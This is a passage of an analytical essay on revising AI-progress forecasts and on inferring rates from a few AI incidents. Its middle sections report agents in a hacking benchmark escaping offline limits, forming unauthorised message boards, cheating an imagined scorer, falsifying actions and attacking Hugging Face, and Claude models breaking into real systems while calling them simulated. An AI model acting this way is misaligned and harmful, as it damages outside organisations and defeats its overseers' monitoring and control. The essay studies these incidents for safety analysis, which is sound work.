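The last column looks more reasonable, but it depends on the model being right that small speed-ups were much more common. They were common in the model because of an assumption the AI Futures Project made in December 2025, which METR's report contradicts. Someone who no longer trusts that assumption should expect the truth to lie between the last two columns.

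Another way to revise the forecast is to break the model into parts and ask which ones the observation tests. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, did this for the feedback loop in which AI improves itself. Better models supply more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which in turn produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger, because labour had grown much more than he would have expected from two years' worth of ECI progress. This agrees with TasteVal, in which each ECI point began to bring a much larger gain in research skill.

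He strengthened the second link only slightly. The pace of progress had roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but a shortage of compute could still cap progress at several times today's pace. He also strengthened the third link a little, because some of the acceleration seemed to come from progress being easier than expected. As a result, his forecast of when research would be automated changed a lot, while his view of whether automation would lead to runaway improvement changed less.

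### From doubled progress to tenfold productivity

Cotra also took METR's figure apart, working backwards from the pace of progress to what AI must be doing for researchers. The argument fits into two equations:

pace = (1 − s) + s × a

a = L^w × C^(1 − w)

Here *s* is the share of past progress that came from better algorithms (the rest came from more training compute), and *a* is how many times faster algorithms now improve. *L* is the productivity gain from AI, *C* is the compute available for experiments relative to its old trend, and *w* is the weight of labour relative to that compute. If *s* and *w* are both one half and *C* = 1, a pace of 2 requires *a* = 3 and *L* = 9. Each row of the next table changes one assumption.

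| Assumption | Productivity gain needed |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 9 times |
| Algorithms supplied two-thirds of past progress | 6.3 times |
| AI raised the pace to 1.7, not 2 | 5.8 times |
| Labour has a weight of 0.7 | 4.8 times |
| Labour has a weight of 0.3 | 39 times |
| Experimental compute is twice its old trend | 4.5 times |

The weight given to labour affects the result most. At a weight of 0.3, the result almost equals the fortyfold gain that Anthropic said in April it would need, so the gap between Anthropic's figure and Cotra's could come from this weight alone.

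Cotra raised the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner. Suppose total research effort used to grow by 50% a year, just enough to keep algorithms improving at a steady pace. At 2.5 times that pace, effort has to grow by a factor of 1.5^2.5, or 2.8, each year. Hiring and compute still supply the old 50%, so AI has to provide the rest. Because effort rises only with the square root of productivity, a productivity gain that started at 6.3 must reach about 11.5 within six months.

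Cotra likens a tenfold gain to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside the company, rather than to each researcher having a team of ten. If the gain keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first endorsed similar reasoning but later rejected it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very likely gave its researchers more compute for experiments, since a company has good reason to do so when its researchers become more productive. Doubling experimental compute would by itself make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast, according to a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

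Tadepalli also argues that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to giving up frontier AI. OpenAI gave its own staff a similar choice and estimated that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a gain of only about 1.3 times.

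The trade-off question is better than asking people to name a multiple, because it makes them think about what they would lose. But OpenAI's researchers were comparing frontier AI with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, rather than with no AI, so the gain over no AI must be larger than 1.3. Tadepalli agrees that it was probably higher. Nobody has published answers to the same question from Anthropic's staff.

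### Benchmarks and work inside the companies

Naam disputes the forecasts by looking at what AI can do in ordinary research work. At an 80% success rate, the projected time horizon was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which figures are compared. With Google's figure, the ratio was 177. When Naam used the benchmark score of the matching model instead of the frontier trend, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

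The size of the gap also depends on the success rate chosen. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that OpenAI's agents, working on their own, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Fitting METR's curve to that result and the 12-minute figure gives a horizon of roughly two hours at a 50% success rate. METR's figure for the best models at that rate is about 40 hours, or about twenty times as long. The agents complete many long tasks but also fail many short ones, which greatly lowers their horizon at an 80% success rate.

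A constant gap between benchmark horizons and horizons for real work would delay the forecasts without refuting them. If horizons for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach the current benchmark level in about 16 months if the gap is twentyfold and about 25 months if it is 133-fold. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. But four months is very little data for estimating a growth rate, and anyone who distrusts a short acceleration for that reason should also distrust this slow growth.

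Todd had urged such caution about Mythos Preview in the spring, arguing that one model above trend should barely move the best estimate. But he also named five things to watch: Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success, whether the next one or two big releases were above trend, Anthropic's revenue growth, better estimates of researchers' productivity, and the price of compute, which had risen 30% in four months after years of falling.

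By October, Todd had a reason to be less patient. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone, himself included, had underestimated it. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Waiting for more data isn't neutral when most errors have been in the same direction, although 18 months of such errors can't guarantee the direction of the next one.

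In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI could transform society, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit that transformation more than progress in capabilities does. Capabilities may also be uneven, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply to open-ended work than to tasks with checkable answers. Consistent with this, models in METR's latest tests failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). But checkability can't be the only problem, because OpenAI's agents also failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models), where tests can often show whether code works.

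The two camps disagree about the same chart. Anthropic has published the share of its research tasks at each level of automation, and Lifland and colleagues extended those trends to forecast an SAR in late 2027. Narayanan expects no sudden change even if AI does nearly all the tasks. In software engineering, AI came to write almost all the code at many companies, but output rose only moderately and the companies still needed engineers. He argues that AI will do any work people can specify, and people will keep the hard-to-specify work between those tasks.

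| Forecaster | Position | Observation that should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | An SAR is likely in 2027 | AI's speed-up is still about 1.7 in mid-2027 |
| Cotra | AI makes researchers about ten times as productive | Anthropic's staff would trade frontier AI for a modest amount of compute |
| Naam | Benchmarks greatly overstate AI's ability at real work | Internal horizons start to double as fast as METR's |
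| Todd, in spring | A few months are too little to show an acceleration | The next big releases are also above trend |
| Narayanan | Automating tasks won't cause a sudden jump | Progress speeds up sharply as people leave the research process |

Todd named his test in advance. Narayanan (2026) also named one, in general terms. He said in July, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that his framework holds until some discontinuity, such as AI improving itself, breaks it. The other entries follow from each forecaster's argument. Most of them require data that only the companies have.

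### Refit, average or widen

When forecasters can't yet repair a model but have to publish, the simplest response is to refit it to recent data only, as the AI Futures Project did in April. Refitting is fast and needs no theory, but with few data points, forecasters can mistake a one-off for a trend. It also corrects only the fitted quantities, so it doesn't help if the model combines its parts incorrectly.

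Forecasters can also keep both the old and new models and give each a probability, rather than average their predictions. Anthropic's index rose by about 15 points a year at the old rate and about 29 at the recent one, so over the next six months the old line predicts a gain of 7.5 points and the new one a gain of 14.5. The average, 11, is 3.5 points from both. If AI models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, either result would look like a fairly ordinary miss for the averaged forecast, and the forecaster would learn little. If the two lines are kept separate and errors are normal, a gain of 14.5 after six months would favour the new line by about 450 to 1.

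The forecaster can also leave the central estimate alone and widen the uncertainty around it. This makes most sense when nobody can name the missing mechanism, as in November. The range should widen towards both earlier and later dates. A forecast of an SAR "between 2027 and 2040" will rarely be wrong, but it is too vague to help planners much. Keeping two models is usually better when there are two specific explanations. Most forecasts need some widening as well, because the list of explanations is never complete.

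### One report counted several times

Within two weeks of METR's report on 5 November, five published reactions took the acceleration seriously. They came from Cotra; Davidson; Lifland and colleagues; Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*; and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All five were responding to the same investigation of one company, although a reader who saw them all could easily think that evidence was accumulating.

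Suppose the report multiplies the odds of a fast takeover of AI research by four. Someone who started at 10% should move to 31%. Counting the five reactions as separate evidence would apply that multiplier five times and raise the probability to 99%. The reactions contain new arguments, which can justify some further movement, but five people changing their minds after reading the same report adds very little evidence.

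The methods used by Lifland and colleagues have the same problem. Their dates mostly agree on 2027, but they are not independent estimates. The filtered model and the research-taste line both start from the faster pace METR reported, and two others can use staff's own reports of their productivity. If Anthropic's index overstates its recent progress, several of the dates move later together.

### Should forecasters update all the way at once?

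Mowshowitz thought many of the November revisions were months overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace all along. He also worried that some people had overreacted, and put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli thought people were updating too quickly and in a suspiciously one-sided way.

This disagreement stems from a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing the next evidence. Anyone who can predict that their forecast will rise should raise it now. Some people conclude that a forecaster whose estimates keep moving in one direction is making a mistake, and should jump straight to where the estimates are heading.

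A forecaster can revise an estimate in the same direction month after month without making an error. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI progress will stall, with the stall equally likely to begin in any of the next ten months. If no stall has begun, the chance of continued progress rises to 52.6% after one month, 66.7% after five, and 90.9% after nine. These revisions are correct because each month also carried a small chance of a stall, which would have sent the estimate to zero. In the first month, a 95% chance of rising to 52.6% and a 5% chance of falling to zero average out to the original 50%.

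It makes sense to revise a forecast fully and at once when it depended on a particular obstacle that is now gone. The AI Futures Project had assumed that until AI could fully automate coding, it would speed up research only slightly. If METR's estimate is roughly correct, forecasters have no reason to abandon that assumption gradually. The estimate is much weaker evidence about whether an automated AI researcher would soon lead to AI that outperforms experts in every field, a question that Tadepalli points out METR did not study.

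The direction of this group's past revisions would have been a poor guide to its next one in any case. Its largest revision before November 2026 came less than a year before METR's report and moved its forecast date for automated coding three to five years later.

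## What does one incident show when there is no trend to compare it with?

The AI Futures Project could say how surprising METR's November estimate was because its model had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large. Nobody can do this for the first serious incident of a new kind, since there are no earlier cases to fit a trend to.

A single well-documented incident shows that an event of its kind is possible. It also gives some evidence about how often such events happen and what causes them, but the rate remains very uncertain, and establishing the cause takes an investigation.

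In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks AI agents to break into practice software through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but many found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and hundreds joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and that OpenAI connected it to its own models four days later. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the incident the first publicly known attack that an autonomous AI system had planned and carried out.

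The incident showed that AI agents can do such a thing without a person directing them, but it proved this only for a hacking test with reduced safeguards.

### One failure in ten thousand runs

Suppose a company has completed 10,000 independent test runs without a failure. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so this is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

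If one of the runs had failed, the upper bound would be the rate that gives a 5% chance of seeing at most one failure, which is about 4.7 in 10,000. The matching lower bound is about 1 in 195,000. So a single failure is compatible with rates that differ by a factor of more than 90.

These bounds ignore what the forecaster believed beforehand. Bayes's rule includes it, and a convenient way to describe beliefs about an unknown rate is a gamma distribution, which has a shape a and a second parameter b. The expected rate is then

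(a + failures) / (b + runs)

The parameter a acts like the number of failures the forecaster has already counted, and b like the number of runs. One new failure adds 1 to a and hardly changes b, so it multiplies the expected rate, a/b, by about (a + 1)/a. The next table shows three forecasters who all initially expect one failure in 100,000 runs.

| Shape a | Expected rate after one failure | Increase |
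|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 91,000 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 1 in 50,000 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,100 | 11 times |

The forecaster in the top row has a prior equivalent to having seen ten failures in a million runs, so one more is no surprise. The forecaster in the bottom row thinks failures are probably close to impossible and puts half the probability on rates below 1 in 17 million. The other half is spread over much higher rates, and after one failure almost all the probability is on those rates. A heavy-tailed prior similarly lets a single extreme reading dominate the estimate.

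A longer clean record doesn't reduce this effect, because clean runs increase the denominator and leave *a* unchanged. If the third forecaster sees another 990,000 runs without a failure, the expected rate falls to 1 in 10 million. The next failure still multiplies it by 11, to about 1 in 910,000. After a failure, a company with a spotless record should revise its estimate by a larger factor than one that has had ten failures, even if its estimate remains lower. This is awkward in practice, because people are most confident in their estimate when the record is spotless.

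### When hundreds of failures count as one

These formulas assume that runs are independent, but the OpenAI agents' runs were not. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used an improvised message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

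OpenAI did not disclose exactly how many agents it launched. If it was 20,000, someone who treated the agents as independent would calculate that 3.5% of them attack outside companies, with a 95% interval of 3.2% to 3.8%. By that calculation, repeating the test would almost certainly produce hundreds of attackers again.

However, the agents did not decide independently. The share of agents on the board who took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them announced a breakthrough. Suppose each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 20,000 chance of starting such an attack, and hundreds joined whenever one did. If the run were repeated many times, 37% of the repeats would have no attackers and the rest would have hundreds. The 700 agents are therefore closer to one observation than to 700 for estimating how often an attack starts, though they are much better evidence of how readily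 other agents join in.

The attack on an outside company might have been a fluke, but the unauthorised messaging is hard to dismiss as one because it started several times. OpenAI traced the first message board to May. It wiped the board in early July while repairing a shared service, and agents built new ones within days. METR found that another board had appeared about five hours before the main one.

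Dependence also limits what we can infer from a clean record. If a company tests 10,000 agents one at a time and none fails, the upper bound of 3 in 10,000 applies to agents working alone, not to thousands of agents that can find one another.

### From a security problem to misalignment

OpenAI had several chances to notice the behaviour before July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded a shared service, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, then the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the response did not know how significant the messages were.

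When OpenAI announced the attack, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "significant security incident". thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* includes this statement and one from OpenAI researcher Micah Carroll, who already saw the attack as evidence of misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. By 26 August, OpenAI had taken the same position. It called the incident a "warning shot" and listed four patterns of misalignment behind it: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents.

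The reinterpretation came partly from OpenAI going back over the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. Two of the behaviours, probing surrounding systems and sharing information with other agents, had become more common as training went on. So there had been a trend to compare the incident with, but nobody had plotted it. The trend is easier to see now because OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to improve its detection of these behaviours. Still, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* argues that the warning signs were not well hidden.

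Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was also wrong about what had happened. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she lists five mistaken beliefs.

| What Cotra had believed | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| A few agents had broken out separately, or one had created several others | About 1,200 separate agents formed large teams |
| Reports that agents left each other notes were garbled or described something minor | Agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week |
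| The agents wanted to steal the answers | They could already work out the answers, and mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored |
| Agents pursued success on their own tasks | Many helped the group, and some risked failing their own task to do so |
| Agents did not hide misbehaviour in sophisticated ways | About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified actions |

The third finding changes the explanation most. In their written reasoning, the agents said an automated scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents would have received full marks for the answers they already had, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing. The falsified actions that METR found were small experiments aimed at the same imagined scorer, and the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

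Cotra concluded that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, but nobody has a scale for checking that. The five corrections are much better supported, and they show why counting incidents misses so much of the evidence. The rate calculation counts the attack as one event, but its roughly 1,300 transcripts contained a great deal of evidence about how agents behave in groups.

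METR's evidence has limits too. OpenAI defined the period under investigation, and nearly all the transcripts came from a single week in July. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the reading, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

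Anthropic's explanation changed similarly. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during exercises that were supposed to be offline. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July, Anthropic judged these cases to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of a simulation.

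In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about their own beliefs. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which had published malicious software on a public site while describing its surroundings as simulated. Researchers showed fresh copies of the same model the outputs it had received, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems, whereas the model had clearly done so for only about 1% during the incident.

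The researchers also replayed parts of the transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to say so, but no less likely to continue. Only an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet stopped the model from publishing the software as it had before. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, which it regards as more severe forms of problems it had already reported. It found no single cause in training.

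Both companies began with the explanation that least changed what they already believed, and moved away from it after studying the transcripts. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to treat a company's first explanation as provisional.

### A hacking test with the safeguards off

Many commentators thought the Hugging Face incident was much less significant than the headlines suggested. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, pointed out that OpenAI had taken a system designed for hacking and told it to hack. The benchmark's creators had already reported that agents often used a different weakness from the one they were given. On this view, the only new information was that OpenAI had been careless.

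Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, also blamed the company, quoting the security specialist Dan Guido, who described "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick worried that talk of unstoppable machines would lead politicians to regulate the wrong thing, and thought that audits, incident reporting and liability rules would address what had gone wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that describing the models as autonomous helps OpenAI avoid responsibility.

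The security experts Alex Stamos and Alan Woodward went further and said that the models had simply done what they were asked. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just* disputed this before the investigation was finished. The benchmark's published instructions specify both the target and the weakness to use, and rule out other methods. METR later confirmed that OpenAI's agents had received such instructions. Agents had also written in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and most of them joined it anyway, though a few refused. The claim that they were following instructions is therefore the weakest of the arguments for playing down the incident.

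The argument from missing safeguards is stronger. OpenAI built a new test to measure how often its models try to compromise the systems around them during ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that ordinary users face a much lower risk, but it doesn't make the risk negligible for a company that runs a huge number of agents. If agents without these safeguards did this in 1 run in 100, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 100 cases in a million runs.

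*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* objects that OpenAI tends to confuse suppressing the symptoms of misalignment with reducing misalignment itself. The distinction matters because OpenAI ran the July tests without these controls and will sometimes have reason to do so again.

The set-up was also unusual. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. So the attack is mainly evidence about how agents behave when they can't complete a task honestly. But such tasks also exist outside this benchmark. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* raises the worry that training tasks have similar flaws, which would teach models that cheating is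 rewarded.

Highlights From The Discourse also includes a warning from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research to the many people who had taken the attack as proof that current alignment training doesn't work. Shlegeris thought this didn't follow, because OpenAI might not have given some of the models any alignment training. METR has since reported that OpenAI had not built the main model to be purely obedient or to display dangerous behaviour. But OpenAI removed some details of how the model was trained, so Shlegeris's objection still stands in part.

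The small amount of damage the agents did was also offered as reassurance. The same post compares this to taking comfort from a mild first symptom of cancer. If 1 in 100 agent incidents were catastrophic, the first would be mild 99% of the time, and if 1 in 10 were, it would be mild 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is only 1.1, so a mild first incident hardly helps us choose between these two rates.

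Most of the remaining dispute goes away once we separate two factors:

rate of incidents = rate of opportunities × chance that a model takes one

Klonick, Newport and Khlaaf mainly discuss the opportunities OpenAI created by securing its test poorly, while people worried about misalignment discuss what the models did with those opportunities. Neither account is enough on its own, because poor security explains how the agents were able to attack an outside company but not why they did.

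Researchers can measure the second factor by giving different models the same opportunity. Anthropic did this with a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so these percentages may not apply to real systems. Even so, the results suggest that such incidents have been rare mainly because models have seldom had the opportunity.

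### When separate cases become a rate

Anthropic's incidents look like a better basis for a rate, because the company reported how many runs it had searched. As of July, it had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and Claude had broken into real systems in six of them, or about 1 in 23,500.

Four of those six runs came from the same exercise, whose fictional company shared its name with a real one, and all four attacked the real company. Anthropic therefore counted the six runs as three incidents, or 1 in 47,000 runs. If the three were independent, the 95% interval would be about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000. But the three incidents had a single common cause, since they all took place in environments that the same outside partner had built and that a misunderstanding had left online.

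The number of runs is as uncertain as the number of incidents. In August, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, in a single run of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Four incidents in 481 million is 1 in 120 million, a rate more than 2,500 times lower than July's, even though the number of known incidents had risen. The rate fell because most of the added transcripts gave Claude no opportunity to cause such an incident. Only 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, showed enough sign of internet access for Anthropic to examine them more closely.

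The wide search is reassuring, but it could have missed cases. It found all four known incidents again. If those four were a fair sample, that result would give 95% confidence that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents. They were not quite a fair sample, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search.

Cases at other organisations add a different kind of evidence. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company during a test, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked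 three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) that Google's models had entered three companies' systems.

So OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have each had at least one such incident. Suppose a dozen developers run tests like these, and each independently had a 10% chance of an incident by September 2026. The chance of four or more having one would be only about 2.6%, so 10% is probably too low. The developers are not fully independent, because they train and test their models in similar ways, but that similarity is also a reason to expect more incidents at other companies.

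These cases do not give a rate that a forecaster could extend into next year. OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to keep them offline, Claude used a connection that should not have been open, and the UK testers deliberately provided one. Adding the cases together would combine different kinds of opportunity and different definitions of an incident. A usable rate requires one definition, a count of the runs in which a model had a real opportunity, and a rule for counting cases that share a cause.

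### Searching harder after the first case

The public record of these incidents contains almost nothing before July 2026 and then several disclosures in eight weeks. A chart of disclosures would show a sharp break in the trend, even though the earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in January and others date from April. Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had found its first three by the next day.

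Suppose incidents happen at a steady rate of one a month and companies notice a tenth of them, so they report about one a year. Then a famous case prompts the companies to search the past year's records, and they find 80% of the incidents they had missed. That adds about nine reports in a single month, although the rate of incidents hasn't changed.

The extra cases are real, so the search makes the total more accurate. But forecasters go wrong if they compare a period that people searched carefully with one that they didn't. They can avoid this by dating each incident from when it happened and comparing only periods that people searched in the same way. Incidents may still have become more frequent in 2026, since models became more capable and companies ran more agents, but forecasters can't tell from the dates of the announcements.

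A search also tends to broaden what people count as an incident. While reviewing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that its models had used login details exposed online to enter four accounts on four other services, plus a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI distinguished these from the break-in at Hugging Face, which compromised a whole platform, but some people began saying that OpenAI had hacked four companies. Before July, cases this small might never have been made public.

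Unreported incidents create the opposite bias. *The Hugging Face Incident* raises the question of how many similar cases went undetected. OpenAI recognised its connection to the attack only after the victim had published its findings. Anthropic had reached two affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A developer that reports no incidents may have had none or may not have looked for them.

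Continuous monitoring would make future counts easier to compare, because the search effort would no longer depend on the news. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and testing that lets them use tools, and Anthropic has also expanded its monitoring. Their counts from late 2026 onwards should be more comparable with one another than with anything earlier. The monitoring may still miss some of the worst cases. When Anthropic ran a new monitor on its old transcripts, the monitor caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated.

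## When should an AI company act on an anomaly it cannot yet explain?

OpenAI and Anthropic both took weeks to work out why their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, people still disagreed about what had caused the company's faster progress. A company has to decide what to do before it has an explanation. Judging how likely a danger is differs from deciding whether to guard against it, so a company can reasonably take precautions against one it thinks probably isn't real.

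### From a probability to a decision

Suppose an anomaly points to a danger that has probability p of being real and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs c whether or not the danger is real, and averts a fraction f of the loss if it is. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the company pays c and still expects to lose p(1 − f)L. The precaution is worth taking when

c + p(1 − f)L < pL

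which simplifies to

p > c / (fL)

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would avert a loss of 50. The company should then act if the chance of the loss is above 2%. In the earlier four-hypothesis example, a reading four standard deviations above trend had a 60% chance of being an artefact, a 19% chance of being a one-off and a 19% chance of being a regime change. If either of the last two would cause the loss, its probability is 38% and the expected loss is about 19. Taking the precaution is therefore worthwhile, even though an artefact is the most likely explanation and the company will usually waste its money.

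Which explanations count towards p depends on the decision. If the worry is misuse of this particular model, a one-off is as dangerous as a regime change, and p is 38%. If the worry is that AI has started to speed up its own development, only a regime change counts, so p is at most 19%. The same reading can therefore justify restricting a model but not slowing research.

### When a check is worth waiting for

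A company can often learn more before it acts. In the four-hypothesis example, the independent check has a 40% chance of confirming the reading. If it does, the probability that the reading is real rises to 85%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 6%, which is still above the 2% threshold for taking the cheap precaution. The company should take that precaution after either result, so it gains nothing by waiting for the check.

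For a precaution that costs 10 and averts the whole loss, the threshold is 20%, and the check can change the decision. Acting at once costs 10. If the company checks first, it has a 40% chance of taking the precaution, which gives an expected cost of 4. Otherwise it takes no precaution, and real dangers that the check missed add 1.9 to the expected cost, for a total of 5.9.

That total assumes no harm occurs during the check. Checking first is still better than acting at once if less than about a quarter of the loss would occur before the result arrives. But if the precaution is reversible, the company can act at once and check at the same time. Suppose the precaution costs 1 a month for ten months and the check takes half a month. The company can start immediately and, if the check does not confirm the anomaly, stop after spending 0.5.

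| Policy | Expected cost if no harm occurs during the check | Expected cost if 10% of the loss would occur during the check |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Act at once and continue for ten months | 10 | 10 |
| Check first, then decide | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Act at once, stop if the check fails | 6.2 | 6.0 |

Acting provisionally is the best policy once about 2% of the loss would occur while the company checks the anomaly, which is the main argument for short pauses. A delay is also much easier to reverse than a release, because the company can't undo what people have already done with the model.

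### Why the cheap steps come first

Companies can usually take several precautions, and each one they take leaves less loss for the next to prevent. The table gives invented figures for three precautions, again assuming a loss of 50. Each prevents a fixed share of the remaining loss.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of remaining loss averted | Threshold if taken alone | Threshold after the cheaper steps |
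|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | 0.1 | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Restricted release | 1 | 50% | 4% | 5% |
| Pause in training | 10 | 80% | 25% | 63% |

At a probability of 38%, a pause would be worthwhile if it were the only option. But once the company has taken the two cheaper steps, monitoring and restricting the model, a pause would cost 10 and avert an expected loss of about 6. The company should therefore take those two steps and arrange the check. If the check confirms the reading, the probability rises to 85% and a pause becomes worthwhile as well.

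Before the reading, one-offs and regime changes together had a probability of 4%, which was already above the threshold for monitoring, so the company should have been monitoring all along. An anomaly should trigger only the steps whose thresholds lie between the old probability and the new one.

Taking the easiest steps first works only if those steps address the danger in question. Restricting customers' access, for example, does not restrict agents running inside the company, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

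### Four difficulties

People disagree enormously about L, but they can avoid part of the argument by calculating the smallest loss that would make the precaution worthwhile, c/(fp). At a probability of 38%, a fully effective precaution that costs 1 is worthwhile for any loss above 2.6, so someone who puts the loss at 5 and someone who puts it at 5,000 should both take it. They would still disagree about adding the pause, which is worthwhile only if the loss is at least 83.

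A very large L causes a different problem. If the loss is a million times the cost of a precaution, the threshold for taking it is a one-in-a-million chance of danger, and nobody can ever honestly claim that the chance is lower than that. A company following the rule would then take every precaution all the time, so the rule wouldn't help it decide when to act.

That conclusion depends on treating precautions as safe. A pause may give the lead to a less careful developer, who could then cause the same loss. If it raises the probability of that by r, the threshold becomes

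p > c / (fL) + r / f

For the pause alone, with r at 4%, the threshold rises from 25% to 30%. As L grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second doesn't change, so the threshold never falls below 5%. Even someone who thinks the loss would be almost unlimited has to compare the two risks.

Companies and commentators take this possibility seriously. An analyst told Axios in August that Anthropic would probably be the first to build AI with general human-level ability if the other leading companies slowed down and it did not (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the company's stock-market filing that it won't slow development on its own and that it expects to lose to rivals unless AI helps to build its successors (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). But a company that wants to continue has a reason to overestimate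 r.

For short pauses, r is probably small. The top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a company that pauses for eleven days gives up about 0.4 points of progress, much less than the measurement error of about 2 points on a single model. In a six-month pause it would lose about 7 points, which could easily change who is ahead.

A joint pause would reduce r because no company would gain on the others. Sam Altman raised the idea at a staff meeting in September, though rivals may be hard to persuade (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI later proposed shared limits that developers could pass only after showing adequate safeguards. It wanted the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model but did not specify the exact limit (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

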